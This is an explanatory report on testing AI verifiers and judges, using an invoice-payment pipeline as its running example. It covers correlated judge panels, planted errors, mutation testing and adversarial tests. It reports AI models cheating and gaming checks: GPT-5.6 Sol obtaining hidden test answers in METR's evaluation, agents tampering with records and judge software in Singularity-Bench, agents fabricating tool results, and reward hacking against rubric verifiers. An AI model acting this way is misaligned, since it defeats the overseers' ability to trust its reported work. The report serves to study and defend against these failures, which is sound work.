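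*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families as judges of the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96, and at this correlation even an unlimited panel would stay below 2.6.

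The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help, and the correlation rose to 0.456.

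Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Newer and more accurate models can be even more alike in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Their average accuracy was 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%).

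A high effective number can therefore mislead, and it is not a goal in itself. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges with the same bias favoured the wrong response in up to 20% of cases. The panel's effective number, calculated from its votes, rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet when at least three-quarters of the judges supported a verdict, it was correct only 79.1% of the time. The researchers warn that an effective number of 3.5 doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

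### Requiring everyone to agree or only a majority

Han's formula covers unanimous approval, in which one refusal stops the output. Much of the research on panels covers majority voting. The two rules make different mistakes, as the earlier example with obvious and subtle errors shows. Suppose each verifier passes 30% of wrong payments on average and independently refuses 10% of correct ones:

| Rule | Errors passed if all are equally hard | Errors passed if a quarter are subtle | Correct payments refused |
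|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% | 25.4% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.2% | 14.8% | 41.0% |

Requiring all five verifiers to approve stops more errors in both cases, but it also blocks far more correct payments. Subtle errors weaken both rules. When all five verifiers had to approve, they let through about 1 error in 7, although the rate had seemed to be 1 in 400.

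Larger panels widen the difference. As a panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to pass any error that each member is more likely than not to pass. Aksu proves that the share of such errors sets a minimum error rate for majority voting. In this example, a large panel would pass nearly all the subtle errors, which are 25% of all errors. Twenty verifiers who all had to agree would pass about 3% of errors but refuse 88% of correct payments.

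Unanimous agreement is still useful evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when at least one disagreed. But they were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, and their 9.1% error rate on those was far above the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A company that treated nine matching approvals as near-certainty would therefore greatly underestimate its risk.

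Before adding a verifier, a company should test it on what the existing verifiers have passed. If Han's main example applied to the hypothetical month with 20 wrong payments, the first verifier would catch 14 of them. After five verifiers, about one wrong payment would remain each month, and a sixth verifier of the same kind would catch one every four or five months. If the sixth also refused 5% of correct payments, and the first five refused none, it would hold up 49 correct payments every month.

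## Measuring a verifier with planted errors

A company can't tell from ordinary work how many errors its verifier misses. In the hypothetical month, 20 of the 1,000 proposed payments were wrong, but nobody in the company knew which ones. If the verifier approved three of them, the company might hear about one from a supplier and never learn about the other two. To measure the verifier's error rates, the company can take payments it knows to be correct, plant errors in copies of them, and count the verifier's mistakes on the originals and the altered copies.

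### Preparing the test

1. Collect payments that someone has checked and found correct, including unusual ones such as part deliveries and foreign currencies.
2. Copy them and plant one error of a stated kind in each copy, such as a changed account or a repeated invoice.
3. Confirm that each planted error really makes the payment wrong.
4. Remove every sign of which items are wrong.
5. Run the verifier several times on each item, in separate sessions.
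6. Report both error rates, and break down the false acceptance rate by kind of error.

The unusual payments test whether the verifier accepts everything the rules allow. In *VerifierBench*, 1,344 of the 1,566 correct test cases are alternatives to the standard solution, such as another route to the same result. The checking programs that 19 models wrote rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

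A planted error may be harmless, and the answer key may be wrong, as in the benchmark tests that OpenAI audited. *VerifierBench* ran each benchmark's own checker on every test case and investigated any disagreement with the label. It dropped 45 of its 267 tasks, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passes. *WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) planted bugs in Java projects and kept only the bugs that made a test fail.

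A verifier can also find planted errors from their position, without checking the work. To prevent this, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) places its altered numbers between 40% and 70% of the way through a mathematical solution, so a judge can't find them by looking only at the first or last step. The verifier also shouldn't have access to the answer key. In Song's cross-model experiment, one reviewer may have been able to open it.

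### Reporting both error rates for each kind of error

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, paired each faulty record of an agent's work with a clean one from the same task. They made 49 pairs for each of 13 kinds of fault, 637 in all. Every verifier below used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verifier | Faulty records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
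| Autorubric, given the agent's full action log | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, given the full action log | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, default settings | 52% | 43% |

Agent-as-a-Judge detects more faults than Gandalf with the full log, but it also flags six times as many clean records. The researchers designed both Sauron and the faults, so Sauron's lead needs independent confirmation.

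A verifier can do well on average and still miss nearly every error of one kind. Overall, Autorubric with the full log flagged faulty records 71 percentage points more often than clean ones. But when the agent's claims contradicted the data it had left behind, Autorubric flagged faulty records 94 points less often than clean ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a grader that detected 91% of planted faults but accepted all 38 cases in which an agent had skipped a laboratory check. A payment verifier with a similar gap might catch most wrong amounts but approve every payment that lacks a delivery note.

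The wording of the verifier's prompt can also matter. Park and colleagues found that models detected 31% of missing reasoning steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. With either prompt, the models raised false alarms on 20% of sound arguments. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90% of missing steps, but false alarms rose to 50%. A company therefore has to test the exact prompt it will use and retest after any change.

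### How much a clean result proves

A verifier that catches all 60 planted errors may still miss the next one. If its false acceptance rate is *p*, the chance that it catches *n* independent errors in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

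- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Planted errors, all caught | False acceptance rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among 60 raises the limit to about 8%, and two misses raise it to about 10%.

These limits apply to the whole mixture of errors. If the 60 errors include ten of each of six kinds, a verifier that catches them all could still have a false acceptance rate of up to 26% for any one kind.

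*From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares ways of checking research claims. A fixed program caught all 553 planted faults, while two LLM judges with the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%. None of the three rejected a clean item, but there were only 19 clean items, so each could have a false rejection rate of up to about 15%.

Related errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors. Suppose a company makes 60 errors by changing 12 invoices in five ways each, and the verifier's results on errors from the same invoice have a correlation of 0.5. By the effective-number formula used for panels of judges, each group of five counts as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent errors, so the 60 errors count as about 20. Even if the verifier catches all 60, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as roughly 14%, instead of 5% if the errors were independent. Running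 the verifier five times on one item measures its consistency, but doesn't provide five independent errors either.

### Mutation testing and code coverage

Programmers have long used planted errors to test their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Barnes (2026) explains in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that mutation testing is needed because ordinary tests confirm what a program does but don't prove that incorrect code would fail them.

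Code coverage, a more common measure, is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Suppose a gate approves payments of up to $5,000 with this rule:

```
if amount <= 5000:
    approve()
else:
    ask_a_person()
```

One test checks that a $4,200 payment is approved, and another checks that a $9,000 payment is referred. Together they run every line, giving 100% coverage. But both would still pass if someone changed the limit from $5,000 to $8,000, or changed "<=" to "<". Tests at $5,000 and $5,001 would catch both changes. A test that submits payments without checking the result could also reach full coverage, but it would catch only changes that crash the program.

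Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if the program counts whole cents, changing "at most 500,000" to "less than 500,001" has no effect. Unless someone removes equivalent mutants, the mutation score understates how good the tests are.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured coverage and mutation scores for ten widely used AI agents. They examined the agents' harnesses, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and carries out its tool calls, focusing on the code that handles the model's output. The gate and executor in a payment pipeline are examples of such code. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44.3% of the relevant lines and killed 33.6% of the mutants. Even in the best-tested agent, Kimi Code, the tests ran 92.8% of the lines but killed only 70.9% of the mutants.

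### "Who Verifies the Builder?"

Sion and April used planted faults to find out whether a separate verifier writes better tests than the agent that built the software. They registered their main hypotheses and methods before the experiment.

The experiment used three small web-style services, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote a service for documents and payments and planted 14 faults in it. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each of the 46 faults was a single local change to a correct program. The changed program had to pass the few visible tests given to the builder. To confirm that the fault was real, it also had to fail a larger set of hidden tests that the builder never received.

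Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. A verifier in a new session then wrote further tests. Some verifiers worked from the specification without the program, some had both from the start, and others wrote tests from the specification before receiving the program. Verifiers with access to the program also received up to six mutants that their tests had missed, so they could add tests for them. The researchers ran the experiment five times per service, making 15 builds in all:

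| Who wrote the tests | Information available | Planted faults detected | Tests that wrongly reject correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, Claude | Specification, visible tests and program | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude, new session | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude, new session | Specification and program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude, new session | Specification first, program later | 95.4% | 0.7% |
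| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, program later | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The Claude verifier that received the specification first and the program later did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only those 12 faults. On the loan service, the builder and every Claude verifier detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

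The builder's own programs were correct in all 15 builds, but it didn't test some of their difficult behaviour. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated request from the same user, even after the user logged out and back in. The builder handled this correctly but never tested it. If a later change broke that behaviour, the builder's tests would still pass, and a customer could pay twice. The builder's tests missed two planted faults of this type in all ten fault-runs, while the best Claude verifier caught them in six.

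Working from the specification also exposed ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the document and payment service, and the Claude verifiers that started without the program asked about some of them. The builder, the Claude verifier that had the program from the start, and GPT-5.5 asked about none of them.

Given the same information, GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than Claude, doing worse on 13 and better on none. As in the earlier cross-model review experiments, the difference may reflect the models' ability rather than the change of provider.

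### When correct programs failed the tests

Sion and April also tried a simple release rule: a program had to pass the visible tests and every test the verifier had written. Since every program was correct, every blocked release was a false rejection. The rule blocked 14 of the 15 builds with the best Claude verifier, 13 with the one given only the specification, 11 with the one given the program from the start, and 4 with GPT-5.5. The builder's own tests blocked none.

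Most of these blocks came from an error in the researchers' own software. Some tests were written to run repeatedly with different inputs, but the software supplied none, so those tests failed on every program. The error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They discovered it because a builder refused to change its correct program and explained why the tests had failed.

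The detection rates in the table exclude the affected tests, so they slightly understate what the verifiers could do. When the researchers ran the tests properly, the best Claude verifier's detection rate rose to 96.1%, and the builder's stayed at about 85%. Blocked builds fell to 8 for the best Claude verifier, 6 for each of the other two, and none for GPT-5.5.

Eight of 15 is still a high rate of false rejection for a verifier with only 0.7% wrong tests. Under the release rule, a single wrong test can block a program. If each test independently had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half the sets of 100 tests would contain at least one wrong test. A company using such a rule needs a way to examine disputed tests before blocking a release.

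The experiment couldn't show how often the rule would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one. Models also wrote two of the three services and reviewed all the hidden tests, so the answer key may contain mistakes that models tend to share.

### Using the missed errors to write better tests

Mutation testing shows which changes the tests missed, so another model can write tests for them. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured how much this helps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote initial tests for a Python module. A critic then received the surviving mutants and had up to four rounds to write tests that killed them. Each new test counted only if it passed twice on the original program. Test runs determined whether each mutant was killed, so no model judged the result.

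Otterson's main experiment used four modules, with five sets of initial tests for each. Otterson saved them and gave both critics the same starting point. When the critic was also Claude Sonnet 5, it killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 94%. The average was 99% on one module and 50% on another.

In a pilot comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 18 percentage points more of the survivors than Claude did (range 4 to 35). One run supplied 39 of the 66 additional kills. In that run, Otterson's software rejected Claude's first reply because of its format and cut off the second at 32,000 tokens, so Claude scored zero. Without that run, the gap was 13 points. The result therefore reflects both how well each model wrote tests and how well it worked with the software. Sion and April found the opposite ranking with different models and tasks.

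In an earlier experiment, Otterson's first analysis found an enormous advantage for the OpenAI critic, with odds against chance of more than 10⁶⁵ to 1. But a length limit had been cutting off Claude's longer replies, and the software had recorded those rounds as killing no mutants. After the correction, the advantage shrank to five mutants in one module, too few for a significant result. As with the programming error that made Jing's gate look stricter than it was, a software failure had produced a plausible but wrong result. A test of a verifier should record crashes and cut-off answers separately from genuine verdicts.

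Otterson's study has a single author, and an AI assistant drafted the paper from the recorded results. The 78% measures improvement against mutants the critic had already received. To find out how well the improved tests detect other errors, a company would need to run them on mutants the critic had not received.

### Artificial bugs and historical ones

Mutants are easy to make but may not resemble developers' mistakes, so Xiong and colleagues tested their test-writing tool, HarnessTester, on both mutants and real bugs. On mutants, it improved the agents' existing tests by about 70% more than the strongest competing tool. They then collected 250 bugs that developers had found and fixed in the ten agents. They gave each tool a bug's location, but not its description or fix. A detection counted if the new test failed on the faulty version, passed on the repaired one, and exposed the same problem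 the developers had found.

HarnessTester detected 43 of the 250 historical bugs (17.2%), while the competing tools detected 2 (0.8%). Its lead was more than twenty to one, compared with a modest lead on mutants. The two tests gave the tools different tasks, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but a company that looked only at mutation scores would have seriously overestimated the competing tools.

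The 17.2% detection rate applies to harder real bugs and a small model. Xiong and colleagues excluded every bug that the agents' existing tests could expose, and all the tools used GPT-5-mini. HarnessTester also found 88 previously unknown bugs in current versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them. One of the bugs could leave a password or similar secret in a browser agent's saved history.

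Qi and colleagues offer some evidence that planted bugs can look realistic. They showed two models pairs of code changes, one planted and one historical, and asked which was more realistic. The models chose the historical change 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, little better than guessing. When the researchers added obvious signs of tampering, those figures rose to 92.0% and 84.5%, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the earlier result.

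A bug that looks realistic can be easy to detect. Qi and colleagues planted bugs in code that existing tests ran and kept only those that a test exposed, while Xiong and colleagues kept only bugs that existing tests missed. Either set could be unrepresentative of the bugs that a particular maker produces.

### Why the maker's own errors may be harder to catch

A planted error usually changes one detail and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Suppose someone raises the payment for the drills from $3,500 to $4,200, but the maker's note still lists 50 drills received at $70 each. The verifier can catch the error by multiplying. But if the maker misreads 50 as 60, its note and total agree, and the verifier can't catch the error by multiplying.

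The person planting errors has to think of them and confirm that they are wrong, so the test won't include a mistake that nobody at the company would recognise. If the maker's own model plants the errors, as in Song's experiment, the test may also leave out mistakes that the model doesn't detect.

Making planted errors resemble natural ones may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models on planted errors to teach them to correct themselves. On multiplication problems, this failed even though the planted errors included nearly all the kinds that the model made by itself. The study concerns training rather than verification, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating similar-looking errors as interchangeable. Tsui's models also missed most of the uncorrected natural errors they were shown.

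Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 148 recorded runs containing genuine agent errors. It located 73% of the marked errors in one set of runs and 43% in another, whereas it had detected 97% of planted faults. Part of the gap arises because Sauron had the harder task of locating the faulty step instead of just rejecting a record.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors. A company can collect wrong payments that its own maker has proposed, test the verifier on them, and report the results separately from those for planted errors. This collection will be biased towards errors that somebody has already noticed. A random sample of approved payments would avoid that bias, but if only 0.3% of approved payments are wrong, an auditor would have to check about 300 to find one.

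## Testing a verifier against an agent that tries to deceive it

A false acceptance rate describes how a verifier handles one mixture of errors. Suppose a payment verifier catches every kind of error except one, which makes up 2% of the maker's mistakes. The verifier then passes 2% of wrong payments. If the maker starts producing only that kind of error, the verifier will pass every wrong payment, although it hasn't changed. A test with planted errors won't predict this, because nobody chose those errors to get past this verifier.

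A maker can start producing errors that the verifier misses without anyone intending it. A company may have the maker produce many candidates and keep one that passes, which favours whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. A developer may train the maker on the verifier's verdicts. Such errors can also arise when someone instructs the maker to get a payment through, either openly or by prompt injection.

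### How cheating changed one model's score

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating it detected:

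| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The model's work is the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

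METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if a company's verifier suddenly refuses fewer payments, the company can't tell from that alone whether the maker agent has improved or has learned to get bad payments past the verifier.

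### What the test has to cover

An agent can get a wrong result past a verifier in several ways, and a test that covers only one says little about the others:

| Kind of attack | How it works | Example in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Text addressed to the judge | The words around the work change the verdict, though the work is the same | An explanation presents a suspicious payment as routine |
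| Missing or altered evidence | The verifier judges an incomplete or false record | The delivery note is missing or gives the wrong quantity |
| Gap in the specification | The work satisfies every written rule but is still wrong | An order for goods that nobody needed matches its invoice |
| Interference with the checking machinery | The verdict does not come from the intended check | A check crashes and the software records a pass |

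*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures the first kind on 800 records of agents doing web tasks. Rewriting the agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions and observations unchanged, raised judges' false acceptance rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. Changing the judge's prompt and giving it more computing time reduced the problem but did not remove it. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the verifier help here but don't close gaps in the specification.

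Testing only the model that gives the verdict isn't enough, because an attacker can also target the records it reads or the software that runs it. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agent safety from a May 2026 search and described adversarial testing of the whole pipeline as "systematically absent". They later repeated the search and found ten eligible studies that the original had missed, so such tests may exist outside the 38. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) offers adversarial trials that a company can rerun on each version of an agent, but they test the agent and not the verifier that checks its work.

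### Setting up a sound test

1. State who the adversary is, what it can read and change, and how many attempts it has.
2. Let it change its approach after each refusal.
3. Decide which passes were wrong using evidence that the adversary can't alter.
4. Pair each attack with a similar honest case.
5. Repeat the test after every fix and every change of model.

For the invoice pipeline, the adversary might be a model that can write any proposal and explanation, sees each verdict and has 200 attempts, but can't write to the warehouse system. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether "no wrong payments passed" refers to ten attempts or ten thousand. The adversary also needs a real incentive to deceive the verifier. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) warns that if a verifier's score barely affects an agent's total reward, the absence of gaming doesn't show how well the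 verifier would resist it.

Testing a verifier against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate how well it works. For example, the injection detector PIGuard caught standard attacks but missed many adaptive ones.

To tell which passes were wrong, testers need an independent record of what happened. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares an agent's claim of success with a fresh grading of its work instead of the recorded score, because the original grader may have made a mistake. The method can show that a claim was false, but not that the agent knew it. In a payment test, the record could be a simulated bank's ledger that the maker can't write to.

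Honest cases show how often the verifier's caution blocks or delays legitimate requests. For example, an attack that asks for payment to a new account could be paired with the same request from a supplier that really has changed banks, with an employee's confirmation of the change on file.

*Gaia2* (2026) illustrates why fixes need retesting. An agent trained on a verifier's verdicts learned to overwhelm the verifier's LLM judge with increasingly complicated content. The developers added a check for this, and further training runs showed that it worked. Rerunning only the old attacks would not have shown whether an agent that was still learning could find another way to get past the verifier.

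### Fifty attempts against a 2% error rate

If each of *n* wrong proposals has an independent chance *a* of passing, then:

- chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

At a false acceptance rate of 2%, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Attempts | At 2% false acceptance | At 0.1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 64% | 4.9% |
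| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time if it receives the same payment 50 times. But a maker that learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the table indicates, and it can then reuse whatever worked.

Retries can also lead to wrong results being accepted even when the maker is honest. Suppose only one attempt in a hundred at a task is correct, and the maker retries until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, only about 32% of accepted results will be correct.

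One remedy is to limit attempts. The gate could refer an invoice to an employee after three refusals, counting attempts by the maker and by any helpers it creates. The gate has to count refusals per invoice, or the maker could start again under a new request number. If the verifier had a 5% chance of refusing a correct payment on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, about 1 correct payment in 8,000 would be refused three times in a row. In practice the share would be higher, because a verifier that misreads an unusual invoice once will probably misread it again.

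A verifier's feedback can also help an agent deceive it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* points out that an agent that can query a verifier before committing to its claims can keep only those that pass. This raises its pass rate even if its work is no better, so the company should also track how many claims the agent makes. Detailed reasons for refusal help an honest agent correct its work, but can also show a dishonest agent how to get past the verifier.

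A company can give the maker more feedback from the first verifier if the finished result then goes once to a second check, from which the maker has never received a verdict. If both checks wrongly accept 2% of attempts and err independently, a maker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of wrongly passing the first check at least once, but only a 1.3% chance of also passing the second (0.64 × 0.02). The benefit disappears if the maker can revise and retry after failing the second check, because it then learns from that check too. The company also needs new held-out cases to replace those on which the maker has already received verdicts.

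### Testing FormalJudge

Zhou and colleagues tested whether FormalJudge, which has a language model extract facts and a solver apply the rules, could detect deliberate violations. They started with 164 recorded actions by an agent doing 30 tasks that combined food delivery, shopping and travel. GPT-4.1 tried to add violations to these records, and GPT-5 confirmed 348 of its 376 attempts. The confirmed violations fall into four levels:

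| Level | What the attack changes | Confirmed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The details of a single action, such as the quantity or cost | 88 |
| 2 | The explanation, so that it no longer matches the action | 88 |
| 3 | The context, for example through ambiguity or distraction | 86 |
| 4 | A history that extends over several rounds | 86 |

Each of eight models served as the verifier in FormalJudge and in five kinds of LLM judge, including some that reasoned step by step and others that wrote Python checks. FormalJudge's detection rate stayed high at every level and was higher than the LLM judges' rates. Their rates varied much more, and some judges built on open Qwen models detected fewer than 25% of violations. More elaborate attacks weren't necessarily harder to detect, because they could leave more traces than a simple breach of a budget.

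This is a useful comparison of verifiers, but it is not a full adversarial test. GPT-4.1 wrote a fixed set of attacks and could not adapt them to refusals. GPT-5 classified the violations, so the test leaves out any it missed. Because all 348 cases were violations, a verifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Another experiment by the same team included honest runs as well as deceptive ones, with 200 of each for every size of agent. FormalJudge classified 91% to 96% of them correctly. The LLM judges classified 78% to 85% correctly for the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% for the largest, which apparently produced more convincing fabrications.

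In the deceptive runs, the researchers had broken the agents' tools, and the agents invented results instead of reporting the failure. FormalJudge's rules closely match that setup. One rule flags a run if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without mentioning the failure. FormalJudge may do worse against kinds of deception that its rules don't cover.

### Adding an LLM judge to Singularity-Bench

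In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attacked the checks of their own benchmark, which asks agents to build six components used in AI development, such as software for training a model. They had language models study the benchmark and propose ways to get an undeserved score, then had another model carry them out. With the standard checks, some attacks succeeded on all six tasks.

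The researchers then added an LLM judge that inspected each submission's files against a checklist. Attacks still succeeded on all six tasks. Some altered the records before the judge read them, and others interfered with the software that ran the judge. A third group got the judge to accept an innocent explanation for incriminating evidence, without tampering with the records or the software.

The team responded by adding five safeguards outside the agent's control. The new system checks whether the agent has changed its environment, restricts its access to outside models, and stops any programs it leaves running. It also keeps a log that the agent can't read or change, and runs the agent's code separately from the judge. This version caught every attack in the study. Most of the safeguards protect the judge's evidence and the software around it, so they would still be useful if the company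 replaced the judge with a better model.

The researchers designed the safeguards after studying these attacks, so an attacker who knew about the safeguards might still find a way around them. The attacking agents were also told to cheat, so their success rate doesn't measure how often agents would cheat unprompted. In an informal run of an earlier version, though, an agent did break the rules without being told to, testing its work on models it wasn't allowed to use.

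### When the verifier's verdicts train the maker

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's better outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. If the reward comes from a verifier, training also reinforces wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a related process on school mathematics problems. A small Qwen model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the correct ones, then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. A hidden comparison with the correct answers, which never affected the training, recorded what was really happening:

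| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge passed | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that all three judges on a panel passed | 44% | 55% |

The last two rows come from the training run, out of three, with the most favourable result for the panel. Averaged over the three runs, the panel's rate rose to 65%. The panel's judges came from three model families, so the trained model had learned more than the peculiarities of its own judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between accepted and correct answers barely changed. The problem also appeared without any training, when a system generated several answers and kept the one the judge rated highest.

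The gap between the share of answers passed and the share that are correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong. Zhou deliberately made this gap large by preventing the models from reasoning before they answered. When the models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap was 9 to 13 percentage points. For a maker that gets 98% of payments right, the gap can't exceed 2 points, but a 2-point gap would still mean that all 20 wrong payments in the hypothetical month were passed.

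Even when told to work out the answer again, the judge in this experiment accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but that fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. This procedure depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which it could do about 93% of the time here. It would help much less on the medical images described earlier, where models that started again usually repeated their mistake or gave a compatible answer. In the invoice pipeline, a judge could calculate the amount owed from the purchase order and the warehouse count before receiving the maker's figure.

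A stronger verifier also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a verifier marking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models rechecked the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met, and the researchers counted how many all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

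Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. A common mistake was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. A payment verifier could make this mistake with a rule that requires both a matching order and proof of delivery.

Even the stronger verifier couldn't make up for gaps in the criteria. Strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges comparing overall quality preferred the answers it gave before training. The criteria mostly rewarded including particular points, and the model's answers became more complete with training but less accurate, concise and relevant.

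A developer can't easily predict which of a verifier's weaknesses a model will learn to exploit during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which models exploited six of eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 training steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training can reinforce the use of a flaw only if the maker happens to try it and the judge rewards it, while a fixed test measures only what the judge accepts. It cites a verifier that often failed such tests but wasn't exploited in training, and a more accurate verifier developed from it that was. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that training can also amplify a weakness, turning a judge's partial tendency into a fixed rule in the model it trains.

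A company can create this pressure without training a model. If it repeatedly rewrites the maker's prompt and keeps the version with the most approved payments, it selects for whatever its verifier approves. It should compare the versions using a separate check whose results never influence the maker. In the experiment with planted biases, a separate auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the judge.

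## Human approvers, model approvers and later audit

If a maker has learned to satisfy its model verifiers, the company may want a person to make the final decision on a payment. That person may know things that aren't in any system, such as that the warehouse has been closed all week, and can phone the supplier. A human approver is also accountable. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, point out that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's legal obligations. If a payment goes wrong, it helps to have a named employee who can explain why they approved it.

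These benefits depend on her actually making a decision. If she gets 200 requests a day, sees one line of text for each, and has never found a wrong one, her approval will probably become a formality. The best measurements of this come from coding agents, which can ask their users for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could also approve that many. In the hypothetical month, a perfect approver would have approved 98% of the proposed payments, because 98% were correct. To measure approvers' attention, we need requests that are known to be dangerous.

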